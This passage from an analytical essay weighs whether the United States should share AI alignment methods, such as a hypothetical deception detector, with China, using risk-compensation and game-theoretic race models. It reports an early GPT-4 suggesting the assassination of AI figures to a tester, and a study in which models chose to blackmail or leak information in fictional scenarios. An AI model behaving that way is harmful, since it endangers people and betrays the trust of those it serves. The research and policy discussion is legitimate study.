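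Karnofsky later joined Anthropic. In a July 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he described how a leading company can get its competitors to adopt safety measures by making them easier to adopt. Reinforcement learning from human feedback spread across the industry, as did constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers according to written principles. Karnofsky acknowledged that some people attribute their spread to commercial value and doubt that the methods do much for safety. He also mentioned Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it harder to trick a model into giving prohibited help. Anthropic had to work to make them function at all, and then work harder to make them practical enough for others to copy.

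If he is right, publishing a method is not enough. A competitor can read about an expensive safeguard and decide not to use it. Descriptions of safety tests are easy to find, yet only five of China's ten leading developers reported results from such tests with any release over the past year, according to figures Thorbecke cites from the research group Concordia AI. Bengio and colleagues say that developers could have prevented many recent incidents with existing methods. Free sharing therefore looks most promising for safeguards that cost little to run. For expensive ones, a bargain has the advantage of letting the leader ask the laggard to use the method as well as accept it.

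Karnofsky also doubts that AI developers are waiting for an excuse to slow down. He thinks many of them don't believe in the risks or don't care, and would be delighted if Anthropic dropped out. He said he would be surprised if the people working on AI in China secretly wanted to go slower. If he is right, a rival will want a lot in exchange for restraint, and the United States gives up little by publishing a detector that would never have been enough to secure it.

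As he says himself, he is hardly neutral, because he is married to Anthropic's president. His argument also addresses only whether companies would slow down because a competitor did, not what they would accept in a trade or what the Chinese government might order them to do.

### What the leader gives up

The main objection to free sharing is that it wastes a chance to obtain restraint. In the last section's example, China accepted a limit only when the United States combined the threat of throttled trade with an offer of alignment knowledge. Once Chinese laboratories can download that knowledge, the United States has only the threat left, and China should refuse the limit. The United States can't then take back what it published and reopen the negotiation.

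Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official, wants talks to aim for agreements that would constrain China's AI development and, modestly, America's, according to MacCarthy and Schonander. In *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, McGuire argues that Beijing won't negotiate in good faith on AI safety unless Washington combines a narrow dialogue with maximum pressure through export controls. He would use chips as leverage rather than alignment knowledge, but anyone who shares his view of Beijing will doubt that sharing such knowledge without conditions would bring much in return.

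Some people who favour sharing accept part of this objection. Sheehan admits that safety in parallel may not be enough, depending on how the technology develops, and would welcome binding agreements as a bonus. Karnofsky thinks real safety requires getting out of the race and having everyone follow the same rules. Both see free sharing as something to do while restraint is out of reach.

The first reply is that bargaining takes time, during which Chinese models run without the detector. Suppose the detector's five-point reduction in risk and the competitive loss of 3 both build up evenly over five years. Publishing at once then gains the United States 0.4 a year, or 2 in total. A deal that includes the compute cap removes 7.5 points over five years and gains 0.9 a year, but only once it is in force. If negotiations take *T* years, China accepts with probability *p*, and the United States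 withholds the detector after a refusal, bargaining is better only if *0.9p(5 − T) > 2*.

With a 60% chance of acceptance, the negotiators have about fifteen months. Even if China is certain to accept, they have less than three years. The first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks between the United States and the Soviet Union took two and a half years. By then, AI developers may also have replaced the models that the detector was designed for. Waiting also raises the question of whether it is right to leave other people exposed in the meantime. The calculation assumes that Chinese developers would use the detector and would not cancel out its benefit by taking more risks. If they did, delay would do no harm, but the detector would not be worth publishing either.

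Conditions may also convince Beijing that AI safety is a pretext for holding China back. Thorbecke describes officials who have watched Washington justify blacklists and export controls on national security grounds, and who fear that it will use safety the same way. An American offer to trade a detector for a cap on Chinese computing power would fit that fear. Chinese researchers could then find it harder to get permission for closer contact with American ones.

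The 2024 talks in Geneva offer some support for keeping bargaining out of safety discussions. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy officials who wanted to lift export controls, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The meeting achieved little, and the two governments held no further official talks on AI for two years. But this was only one meeting, and the Chinese officials might have been just as interested in chips if the Americans had offered a detector for free.

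Publishing alignment research would not end Chinese suspicion while the chip controls remain. After publishing, the United States could still bargain by offering to relax those controls or to slow its own frontier development. A US slowdown is probably closer to what China would want in exchange for slowing down itself.

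## The case for withholding even when something is offered

Conditional sharing and free sharing are both meant to give China the American deception detector. There is also a case for withholding some alignment knowledge, even when China offers something in return.

In the running example, the detector and the compute cap were together worth 7.5 to the United States, against a competitive loss of 3. If the detector also helped China build much better models, raising the loss to 10, the United States would be worse off by 2.5 even if China accepted the cap and kept to it. To come out ahead, the United States would need a concession worth more than 5, twice the value of the cap, and China hasn't offered even the cap.

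Withholding therefore makes sense for knowledge that would greatly strengthen China, or that would leave Chinese AI no safer once developers and officials had changed their behaviour in response.

### How safety work adds capability

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), a commentary from the American research organisation RAND, favours talking to Chinese experts but expresses caution about sharing technical safety work with them. Such work can also improve capabilities, because a method can serve both purposes from the start, a test can become training material, or a discovery can later lead to a better design.

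Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) can serve both safety and censorship. RAND points out that the people who rate a model's answers could reward Communist Party ideology as easily as freedom and equality. A method that stops a model from explaining how to build a bomb can also stop it from discussing a banned book. The position paper *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns of such misuse, but it opposes halting alignment research because badly aligned models are dangerous too.

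Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023), in *Safeguarding the safeguards*, call this the "bad principal problem". The principal is whoever the system serves, and better alignment makes the system more useful to a principal who wants to do harm. They cite an early version of GPT-4 that OpenAI had trained to be helpful but not yet to be harmless. When a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow AI down, the model suggested assassinating leading figures in the field and named some of them. OpenAI then trained the model to be less harmful, but a government that acquired the method could skip that step. *Misalignment or misuse?* (2025) treats whether alignment work makes misuse more likely as an open empirical question, and proposes that technical papers include a short assessment of the danger. Such assessments would help American officials decide what to withhold.

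Chinese developers already have RLHF, so the argument now applies to its unpublished successors. These could also help China commercially. A model that does what customers ask earns more, and its developer can spend the income on a larger training run.

RAND's example of a test that could become training material is an evaluation of how well a model can help with cyberattacks. Many such evaluations use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the model has to break into a system and find a hidden string of text. Finding the string proves that the attack worked, so a developer can collect the successful attempts and train a model to imitate them. *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) did this with 486 successful attempts and raised performance by up to 11.6 percentage points, according to *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (2026). *Improving LLM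 Agents with Reinforcement Learning on Cryptographic CTF Challenges* (2025) presents a benchmark designed for both training and testing, with a practically unlimited supply of challenges.

However, CTF-Dojo's challenges came from public material, so a Chinese laboratory could have built the same thing. An American test is worth withholding if it contains attacks that nobody has published, or tricks for getting the best performance out of a model.

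Interpretability research could help China, but more slowly. RAND says discoveries about the inner workings of models have in a few cases inspired designs that are more efficient but no safer. Efficiency is especially valuable to Chinese developers because they are short of advanced chips. Guest and colleagues mention a 2023 paper on helping models handle longer texts, which says the work "would not have been possible" without inspiration from interpretability. They suspect such effects are small overall, since so many people are already deliberately trying to make models more capable.

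### How much capability spills over

Interpretability has found more practical uses since then. In *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sort the applications in more than 200 papers into improvements in alignment, capability and efficiency. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes early successes in using a model's internal signals to decide what reinforcement learning should reward. The benefit to safety is less certain. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, it isn't clear that current interpretability methods can deal with the serious failures that ordinary testing misses. If the United States shares an interpretability tool such as the deception detector, the research could improve Chinese models more than it protects anyone from them.

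Some training methods seem to make models safer without making them much more capable. *ReSI* (2026) reports safety gains from one such method on four models, including the Chinese models Qwen and DeepSeek. For three of the four, scores on a broad knowledge test changed by −0.9 to +2.3 percentage points, and all four became slightly worse at following instructions. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) likewise reports that adding synthetic data to a model's initial training has only a marginal effect on general capabilities.

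The small loss measured by exam scores may understate what the leader would give up by sharing methods like these. Such scores can miss the kind of spillover that mattered most with RLHF, which made chatbots cooperative enough to sell.

*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) compared safety scores with general knowledge across about 20 models. One benchmark asks a model to read records of an AI agent's actions and judge which are unsafe. General knowledge correlated strongly with balanced accuracy on this task (a rank correlation of 0.71, where 1 would mean identical rankings), but only weakly with recognising harmless records as harmless (0.16). In fictional scenarios that gave models a chance to blackmail someone or leak information, more knowledgeable models tended to behave worse.

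These comparisons are between finished models, so they can't show how much a single method would add to a Chinese model. They suggest that safety and capability overlap a lot in some areas and very little in others. American officials would therefore have to judge each advance separately.

Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers consider sharing dual-use findings only with people who work on safeguards. This would be hard to arrange with a rival, because the United States couldn't stop a Chinese safety researcher from talking to colleagues who build models.

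### How a safer system can cause more harm

Risk compensation works through decisions about where to use a system. A government might keep a model away from a task because it could fail there, then approve the task once a new safety method makes failure less likely. The model now has more opportunities to fail, some of them where failure does more damage. RAND compares this to "seatbelts and brakes" that let a driver go faster, and notes that a similar fear kept the United States from sharing permissive action links (coded locks for nuclear weapons) with Pakistan.

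Suppose 1,000 offices use a Chinese model. In each office there is a 1% chance a year that the model misleads its users and does 1 unit of harm, so the expected harm is 10 units a year. The American detector halves the chance of failure to 0.5%, which reduces the expected harm in offices to 5. Because this reassures officials, they let the model help run 20 regional power grids. The chance of failure in each grid is also 0.5% a year, but each failure does 100 units of harm, so the grids add 20 × 0.005 × 100 = 10. Total expected harm rises from 10 to 15 units a year, even though the detector halved the model's failure rate.

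If officials had approved fewer than ten grids, the detector would still have reduced the total. If the model had already been running all 20, the detector would have cut the harm from 30 to 15. The result depends on how much officials were holding back before they got the detector.

Guest and colleagues describe a "dangerous valley", in which a system is safe enough for its developer to want to deploy it but not safe enough for society to benefit. If China used such a system to help run its grid, it would get the benefits of a better-run grid, while other countries might bear some of the harm if the model got out of control. Chinese officials could therefore approve uses that made sense for China but not for the world as a whole.

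*AI Safety: A Climb To Armageddon?* (2024) argues, more philosophically, that a safety measure can do harm if it only postpones an AI failure until the system is more powerful. The paper compares this to climbing chalk, which helps a climber keep her grip but means that she falls from higher up if she is bound to fall eventually. The argument assumes that the failure will come anyway, so it wouldn't apply to a detector good enough to prevent it.

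### Formal models of risk compensation

*Notes on risk compensation* (Trammell, 2024) models a single developer that chooses how capable a system to deploy, *C*. The chance of avoiding catastrophe is *e^(−C/S)*, where *S* is the amount of safety work. If the developer avoids catastrophe, its payoff is *C + k*, where *k* is how much better life without AI is than a catastrophe. When *S* is larger than *k*, the developer's best choice is *C = S − k*, which makes the chance of survival *e^(−1 + k/S)*. If *k* is 1, doubling *S* from 2 to 4 lowers that chance from 61% to 47%, because the developer responds by tripling *C* from 1 to 3.

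This extreme result requires the gains from capability to be unlimited. Aircraft are a more ordinary case. If planes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first prototypes, hardly anyone would fly, so there would be fewer crashes. But once flying became common, further safety work made it much less dangerous, because airlines gain little by flying more recklessly. Trammell expects compensation to be partial in most cases.

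Competition can strengthen this effect. The evidence that drivers offset safety improvements is better for NASCAR, where slightly more speed can mean victory, than for ordinary roads. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) models two countries racing to deploy a risky technology. In each round, a country can deploy the most powerful version it knows how to build, deploy a weaker version that it understands better, or wait and learn more. If there is a disaster, each country loses 1. If one country wins without a disaster, the other loses *e*, a number between 0 and 1 that measures the enmity between them.

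In one example, *e* is 0.3 and one country starts a step ahead. If the most powerful version carries a disaster risk above about 20%, both countries can hold off, and they deploy only the weaker version if the laggard catches up. Between about 17% and 20%, the laggard still waits while it is behind, but both deploy the most powerful version if it catches up. Below 17%, both deploy the most powerful version at every stage. A safety advance that cuts the risk from 21% to 16% therefore makes a disaster more likely overall. Further advances reduce the danger again, because both countries are already deploying the most powerful version at every stage.

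Stafford and colleagues prove a similar result for evenly matched countries when the weaker version has a moderate chance of success and carries little risk. They also find that safety advances are more likely to help when enmity is high, since bitter rivals are already taking large risks. This complicates the case for withholding, because the people who make it tend to see China as a bitter rival. They advise only that researchers should sometimes wait to share safety work until it reduces the risk substantially, since small improvements could backfire.

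Modeling Cooperation's *Announcing the SPT Model Web App for AI Governance* presents a related model by Trager and four co-authors, in which competing companies trade safety against performance. After a safety breakthrough, companies can accept more risk in return for more performance, and competition can cancel the entire safety benefit. Companies that have already pushed performance as far as is practical can't make this trade, so any safety improvement reduces the risk. Modeling Cooperation considers a rise in total risk highly unlikely in practice because it depends on two restrictive assumptions.

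One reader replied to Trammell that AI developers are hardly holding back now, so better safety methods can't reduce their restraint by much. That seems right for chatbots and coding tools but less convincing for weapons. Stafford and colleagues noted in 2022 that major powers had refrained from fielding fully autonomous weapons for fear of terrible mistakes. A method that makes targeting software somewhat more reliable could end that restraint, so the United States has more reason to withhold it than a chatbot filter.

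### Which research carries the least risk

Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and colleagues compare four areas of safety research in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* They consider whether working with a rival would advance AI capabilities, reveal sensitive information, or give the rival an opportunity to do harm.

| Area | Capability advancement | Sensitive information | Opportunity for harm |
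|---|---|---|---|
| Verification: confirming claims about a model or data centre | Usually little, because it confirms what the developer already knows | Inspectors may learn about chips or security systems | A rival could plant a backdoor and fake compliance |
| Protocols: shared procedures and standards | Minimal, because they write down existing knowledge | Little, if negotiators avoid sensitive subjects | No direct access to AI systems, though countries may push standards that favour themselves |
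| Infrastructure: shared computers and software | Possible, because the same tools can help build stronger models | Possible, if it builds on national systems | Misuse of computing power, or tampering |
| Evaluations: tests of capabilities and safety | Techniques for getting the best out of a model can improve a rival's models | A concern for cyber tests, much less so for tests of bias | Little from shared question sets, more from joint tests on each other's models |

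Bucknall and colleagues judge verification and protocols to be the easier areas. A tool that confirms how much computing power a training run used is unlikely to help anyone train a better model. If the two countries develop it in the open and pay outsiders to find flaws, they are also more likely to find a backdoor. Protocols can cover only things both sides already understand, such as what counts as an AI incident.

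Evaluations are harder because a test for a dangerous capability lets a rival measure its progress towards that capability. The techniques testers use can also be valuable in themselves. Telling a model to "think step by step" greatly improved its results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their reasoning models. Bucknall and colleagues don't rule out cooperation on evaluations, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists some research on dangerous capabilities as an area of mutual interest.

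The comparison covers the risks of cooperation but not how much safety each area would bring. Neither a protocol nor a tool for counting computing power makes a model less likely to lie. The United States could share both and leave Chinese models nearly as dangerous as before. But better verification methods would make a cap on computing power easier to check, so sharing them could help the two countries reach a bargain while the United States kept its training methods to itself.

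RAND prefers to discuss risk management, incident reporting and the thresholds at which a model becomes too dangerous, rather than technical subjects. It thinks the United States could learn about incident reporting too, since all three of China's AI regulations at the time required some form of it. RAND admits that these exchanges could also encourage riskier use, but they would be less likely than technical ones to reveal how to build a better model.

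### Rediscovery and the danger of an uncontrolled rival

China will probably discover many alignment methods without American help. Researchers in Hong Kong and Shanghai led the survey by Zhang and colleagues. Bucknall and colleagues report that since 2017, American safety researchers have had more co-authors in China than in any other foreign country. RAND accepts that withholding may only delay Chinese discoveries, but argues that a lead of a few months could still matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

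Rediscovery reduces the benefit of withholding, but it also reduces the benefit of sharing. If Chinese researchers would find the detector in six months anyway, giving it to them now makes their models safer and more competitive for only those six months. If the safety gain outweighed the competitive loss before accounting for rediscovery, it still does. A short lead favours withholding only if it has a lasting effect, such as determining which country first automates AI research. But an unreliable Chinese model could also cause a disaster during those months.

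A stronger China that controls its AI may also be less dangerous to the United States than a weaker China that doesn't. Suppose sharing a method makes China 10 percentage points more likely to win the race. If losing is 30% as bad as a disaster, the method is worth sharing when it cuts the chance of disaster by more than 3 points, and if losing is 60% as bad, by more than 6. Anyone who thinks Chinese dominance would be as bad as a disaster should insist on a cut of more than 10 points, which few alignment advances could achieve.

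Keeping China behind could make it more reckless. In Stafford and colleagues' model, when enmity is high, a laggard with a reasonable chance of winning deploys before it understands the technology. If it catches up, it can achieve the same performance more safely, and the overall risk falls. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models competitors that divide computing power between safety and performance. In that model, however, when safety requires giving up a lot of performance, subsidies that bring the competitors closer together lead them to cut corners. An alignment advance with high capability spillover could therefore make China either more cautious or more reckless by helping it catch up. An advance with little spillover would leave the gap about where it was, so this uncertainty is a much weaker reason to withhold it.

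## When both sides would keep the bargain: formal models

If the United States trades its deception detector for a Chinese compute cap, China could learn what it wants and start racing again, and the United States could stop sharing once it was far enough ahead. Whether the bargain would be self-enforcing depends heavily on how far ahead one side is.

In *The IAEA Solution*, Stafford and Trager (2022) model when both sides would keep a bargain in which a leader shares technical discoveries with a laggard, which in return stays out of the race for one especially powerful technology. The title refers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which helps countries with civilian nuclear energy and checks that those without nuclear weapons aren't building them. Stafford and Trager marked the draft as preliminary, and the Centre for the Governance of AI, the research institute that hosts it, lists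 no journal version.

### Discoveries, accidents and an unknown finish line

Two countries play over an unlimited number of periods. Each has a stock of AI knowledge, counted in whole units, and one country starts ahead. Every period runs as follows:

1. Each country decides whether to do research.
2. A country that does research may make a discovery, which adds one unit to its stock. It may also cause an accident, which hurts both countries.
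3. If a discovery takes a country to a certain threshold, it has built transformative AI, a breakthrough that changes the strategic situation for good. Neither country has any more moves after that.
4. Otherwise, the country that is ahead can give the other as much of its extra knowledge as it likes, or none.

Nobody knows where the threshold is until someone reaches it. It lies beyond what the leader already knows, so a laggard has to catch up with the leader before it can reach the threshold first.

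| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the worked case |
|---|---|---|
| *G* | The leader's initial lead, in units of knowledge | 1, 2, 3 and so on |
| *ν* | Chance that a period of research produces a discovery | 0.4 |
| *θ* | Chance that a discovery at the frontier is transformative AI | 0.1 |
| *φ* and *λ* | Chance that a period of research causes an accident, and its cost to each country | *λφ* = 0.25 |
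| *α* | Total benefit per period from one unit of knowledge | 0.9 |
| *τ* | Winner's benefit per period after transformative AI | 1 |
| *κ* | Loser's cost per period after transformative AI | 4 |
| *δ* | Discount factor: the value today of a payoff of 1 next period | 0.95 |

A period of research costs 1. A unit of knowledge gives the leader *α* if only the leader has it, and gives each country *α*/2 if both have it. Sharing a unit therefore halves the leader's benefit from it, which is how this model represents competitive cost.

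### The bargain and its enforcement

The laggard agrees to stop its research. Each time the leader makes a discovery, it gives the laggard one older discovery, so the gap between them stays the same. The leader keeps the final discovery, transformative AI, to itself.

If the laggard does any research, or the leader makes a discovery and shares none of it, both countries go back to racing for the rest of the game. Game theorists call this permanent punishment a *grim trigger*.

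The leader is certain to reach transformative AI first, and the laggard gets a growing stock of knowledge without paying for research. Accidents are also rarer, because only the leader experiments and the laggard uses only what the leader has already tried. Since the gap never widens, the laggard could go back to racing after fifty periods with as good a chance as it had at the start, and that threat keeps the leader sharing.

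### Why only a gap of two works

With a discount factor of 0.95, a payoff of 1 in every future period is worth 0.95/(1 − 0.95) = 19 today. A shared discovery gives the laggard 0.45 a period, which is worth 8.55 today. Losing the race lowers its payoff by 4 a period, a loss of 76 today.

In each period of the deal, the leader has a 36% chance of making an ordinary discovery and a 4% chance of reaching transformative AI. The laggard also bears an expected accident cost of 0.25. Its expected gain for the period is

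*0.36 × 8.55 − 0.04 × 76 − 0.25 ≈ −0.21*

The game continues to the next period with probability 0.96, so the whole deal is worth −0.21/(1 − 0.95 × 0.96), or about −2.4, to the laggard. The laggard may lose even more by racing.

The leader makes its choice just after a discovery. If it shares, it gets 8.55 from the discovery and another 35.3 from continuing the deal, for a total of 43.9. If it doesn't, it gets the full 17.1 from the discovery and enters a race with its lead one unit longer. The payoffs below come from solving the model with these values, and they exclude what both countries already earn from earlier knowledge.

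| Gap | Laggard keeps the deal | Laggard races | Leader shares | Leader keeps the discovery and races |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −2.4 | 1.7 | 43.9 | 40.8 |
| 2 | −2.4 | −4.7 | 43.9 | 43.1 |
| 3 | −2.4 | −8.2 | 43.9 | 44.4 |

At a gap of 1, the laggard has a good chance of overtaking the leader and prefers to race. At a gap of 3 or more, the leader is so likely to win that it prefers to stop sharing. Stafford and Trager found that both sides prefer to keep the bargain only at a gap of 2, and even then the leader gains less than 1 by keeping it.

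Lowering the penalty for losing can prevent a deal, because it makes racing more attractive to the leader. If the penalty falls from 4 to 1, the laggard will comply even at a gap of 1, where the deal is worth 23.5 to it and racing 21.0. At the same gap, however, keeping its discovery and racing is now worth 45.0 to the leader, while sharing is still worth 43.9 because the leader never loses under the deal. The leader refuses to share at this or any other gap, so there is no deal.

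This is discouraging for a trade between the United States and China. The leader shares because it is afraid of losing, and American officials don't sound very afraid. If an administration thought Chinese AI was as far behind as Bessent thinks Chinese chipmaking is, it would have little reason, in this model, to give up anything to keep China out of the race. China might also think the gap is smaller than Washington does, and so ask for more than Washington would offer. Stafford and Trager avoid that problem by assuming both countries know how large the gap is.

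### When a large gap helps

A large gap doesn't always prevent a deal. If the everyday benefit of AI knowledge, *α*, is low enough, a laggard that falls far behind stops researching, so the leader has no need to share. If *α* is somewhat higher and accidents are harmful enough, a distant laggard would keep racing, but the leader is willing to share just to avoid the accidents the laggard would cause.

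At higher values of *α*, the leader won't share with a distant laggard, and any deal requires a gap that is neither too small nor too large. Stafford and Trager call this the "Goldilocks effect". They find it when discoveries are frequent, any single one is unlikely to bring transformative AI, and the stakes of winning or losing are high. If *α* is higher still, no deal is possible, whatever the gap.

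AI already earns its developers a great deal of money, so Chinese companies would probably keep doing research even if they had no hope of building transformative AI first. The low-*α* case, in which the laggard gives up, therefore looks unrealistic.

### Secret research and hidden discoveries

In one extension, the laggard can do research in secret while it continues to receive the leader's discoveries. Using its own discoveries openly would reveal the cheating, as would an accident. For some parameter values, the laggard still does better by cheating, and a leader who expects this never starts sharing. But if transformative AI is many periods away, or accidents are likely or damaging, a small chance of winning isn't worth the cost of the research, especially when the leader is providing knowledge for free.

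In another extension, the laggard can't see whether the leader has discovered anything, so the two countries can't trade one old discovery for each new one. Instead, the leader promises to hand over one unit every *K* periods. Because discoveries come at random, the gap between the countries now drifts. If the leader has a long run of bad luck, the gap may close completely, and the leader will have nothing to hand over when the next unit is due. The laggard can't distinguish bad luck from cheating, so the deal collapses. Stafford and Trager still find parameter values at which both sides would enter such a deal and keep to it.

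Each extension takes away only one side's ability to monitor the other. A real bargain would probably have both problems, with American inspectors unsure about Chinese data centres and Chinese engineers unsure what American laboratories had held back. Stafford and Trager accept that countries will often need at least some way to detect large-scale cheating.

### Why payments can unravel

The leader could instead pay the laggard to stay out of the race. A single payment up front fails because the laggard can take the money and race anyway. Regular payments are also a problem because the gap between the two grows with every discovery the leader makes.

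Suppose the leader would stop paying once the gap reached 6, since by then the laggard would have given up racing. At a gap of 5, the laggard knows that one more discovery will end the payments, so it starts racing while it still has a chance. The leader expects this and stops paying at 4. The laggard then has reason to race at 3, and the same reasoning applies at every smaller gap, so the two countries never make the deal. Sharing knowledge avoids this because the gap stays the same.

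Stafford and Trager find that payments unravel in this way when discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is far off. When discoveries are rare, payments can last long enough to satisfy the laggard. Payment sometimes works where sharing doesn't.

The same reasoning applies to benefits that the leader can withdraw, such as access to its models over the internet. The leader might like being able to cut off access, but a laggard that expects to fall further behind will also expect the leader to do so. China would at least keep any alignment knowledge it had already received, although the United States could stop sending more.

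### How safety knowledge differs

In this model, the leader shares useful technology that it has already made safe, so the laggard can use it without any risk of an accident. Nobody invests in safety, and every period of research is equally dangerous. The deception detector differs from this technology because its main purpose would be to lower the risk of an accident.

Lowering that risk can make the bargain impossible. Stafford and Trager don't consider this case, but their example is easy to adapt. Suppose a new method cuts the expected loss from accidents in a period of research from 0.25 to 0.10 for both countries. At a gap of 2, the leader now gets 45.5 from sharing but 46.3 from keeping a discovery and racing. At a gap of 1, the laggard still prefers to race, so no gap supports a deal.

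The leader had been sharing partly to avoid the accidents that a racing laggard would cause, and that risk is now smaller. The leader ends up worse off. With a starting gap of 2, its expected payoff is 28.2 in the safer race, compared with 37.2 under the original deal. The laggard's expected payoff rises slightly, from −2.4 to −1.3.

This example is fragile because the leader was only just willing to share. The deal would survive if the expected loss from an accident fell only to 0.18. But the danger of racing is one reason the two sides keep the bargain, so the United States should consider how a detector would affect both sides' willingness to race as well as its effect on Chinese models.

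The model also treats knowledge as a single quantity. Rosenstock (2023), in *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics*, objects that knowledge consists of evidence and a framework for drawing conclusions from it, and that different parts of it give the recipient different information. An American laboratory could give China the detector's code but not the record of cases where it fails. Washington might count that as a discovery delivered when Beijing did not. Under a grim trigger, this disagreement would restart the race permanently.

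Stafford and Trager acknowledge that a real agreement would need a way to measure knowledge. They suggest that the leader could hand over all its research up to a certain date, or disclose particular milestones on a schedule. A cutoff date would avoid arguments about what counts as one unit of knowledge, but it would also give the laggard the leader's older capability research.

Other models do include safety choices. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) model a race for a dangerous military technology in which states can trade safety for performance. They mainly study how the danger depends on what states know about each other's capabilities. They find that races are usually more dangerous when a small lead in performance makes victory much more likely.

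### Safety research as a condition of a pause

*Agreements Have a Clock* makes safety research part of the agreement. Two countries pause their capability research and pay to monitor each other. In the main example, each country's payoff is 2.5 if both comply and 1.0 if they race openly. A country that cheats gets 3.2 if it isn't caught in time and 1.0 if it is. Cheating is therefore no better than complying if the chance of being caught in time is at least 32%, since *3.2 − 0.32 × 2.2 ≈ 2.5*.

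The agreement is worthwhile only if monitoring costs each country no more than 1.5, the difference in value between complying and racing. As growing computing power makes secret cheating quicker, more monitoring is needed, and its cost to each country rises from 0.86 at the start to 1.80 after two years. The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, when the cost passes 1.5.

Suppose the countries also agree to match each other's safety research and verify that they do. In the paper's simulation, this lowers the chance of a catastrophe by about a third. If it cuts the risk under the agreement from 10% to 6.8%, compliance becomes worth 2.6, and the agreement can last 25.5 months.

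This works because the safety benefit disappears if either country cheats. That assumption is reasonable for ongoing research, which a country can stop doing, but not for a finished method, which the laggard would keep. If knowledge reduced every risk by a third, including the risks of cheating and racing, complying would be worth 2.6 and racing 1.4, so the countries would gain less from cooperating and pay for less monitoring. They would need 12.6 months to respond to cheating, but in the example they have only 12, even at the start. The agreement would never begin, and the countries would race at a 27% risk of catastrophe instead of cooperating at 10%.

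A continuing exchange therefore seems more useful than a single handover for sustaining an agreement. For example, the United States could share updated tests each year, or send engineers for as long as the cap lasted.

A handover looks much better if no agreement is likely anyway. *Agreements Have a Clock* also simulates a leader that pauses alone for 12 months, after which both countries develop AI until it outperforms the best human experts. The chance of a catastrophe is 94%, but it falls to 47% if the follower adopts half of the leader's progress in safety.

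These figures all depend on assumptions about how dangerous AI is and what countries value. When the paper replaces the risks chosen for its main example with those from its own simulation, the agreement is possible only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to cheating.

### Restraint without an exchange

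Rivals may also slow down without giving each other anything. In *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two companies that each choose how fast to develop AI, from 0 (a complete pause) to 1 (full speed). They think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

A safety threshold, representing the state of alignment research and preparedness, rises at a constant speed *g* between 0 and 1. When the more advanced company goes beyond the threshold, it risks a disaster that would end both companies' profits. Until then, a company earns *e^(aA − bB)*, where *A* is its own capability and *B* is its rival's. Its own progress matters more than its rival's, so *a* is larger than *b*.

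Two companies that are level at the threshold can pace themselves by advancing at speed *g*, which carries no risk. They can also race at full speed. If the risk beyond the threshold is a constant *h*, there are three possibilities:

- If *h* is below *(1 − g)(a − b)*, the companies can't sustain pacing, because each would gain by racing whatever the other did.
- If *h* is above *(1 − g)a*, racing can't last, because a company would gain by slowing down at the threshold even against a rival that never slowed.
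- Between those values, either can last, and each company's best choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the middle range runs from 0.5 to 1, and Fudenberg and Koh give an example with a risk equivalent to 0.9. For two companies that start level, pacing is worth 0.40 for each unit of current profit, and racing is worth 0.345. But a company can't get the 0.40 by slowing down alone. If a company with a small lead slows down against a rival that always races, it gets 0.340 and loses its lead, so it would rather race too.

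If the rival is willing to pace, the leader slows down at the threshold until the rival catches up, and then both advance together. In one version, if either company breaks this pattern, both return to racing permanently, as in Stafford and Trager's bargain. Each company gets the other's restraint in return for its own, and they exchange no knowledge. But the leader has to give up its lead, which the US government has shown no sign of wanting to do.

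### Why faster safety progress may not end the race

Publishing the detector would correspond roughly to raising *g*, since both companies share the same safety threshold in this model. Faster safety progress makes pacing easier to sustain because companies that pace can advance faster, so they gain less by racing. If the risk beyond the threshold is constant, racing eventually stops being stable as *g* gets close to 1.

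The result changes if the risk starts at zero and grows with distance beyond the threshold. A racing company moves past the threshold at speed *1 − g*. After one unit of time, it is 0.5 beyond the threshold if *g* is 0.5, but only 0.1 beyond if *g* is 0.9. Faster safety progress therefore makes racing both less dangerous and less profitable, and the two effects can roughly cancel out.

Suppose the risk is *k* times the distance beyond the threshold. With *a* = 2, *b* = 1 and a discount rate of 3, racing remains stable at every *g* below 1 if *k* is less than 4. If *k* is less than 2, the companies cannot sustain pacing however fast safety research advances. Fudenberg and Koh still find that faster safety progress never makes pacing harder to sustain. That is more encouraging than Stafford and colleagues' earlier result that a modest safety improvement could tempt countries to deploy a riskier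 technology. The difference is that a company in Fudenberg and Koh's model can use better safety knowledge to advance faster without taking any risk.

Secrecy makes pacing harder because a company that can develop a model internally for some time before its rival notices can build a lead that the rival's response won't erase. With the same *a*, *b* and discount rate, a *g* of 0.5 and a constant risk of 0.8, pacing survives a detection delay of up to about 0.35 units of time. That is roughly how long a company racing at full speed would need to double its profits if its rival stood still. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could reveal progress earlier. Reciprocal disclosure could therefore support restraint even if neither side shared safety methods with the other.

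### A laggard with less fear of disaster

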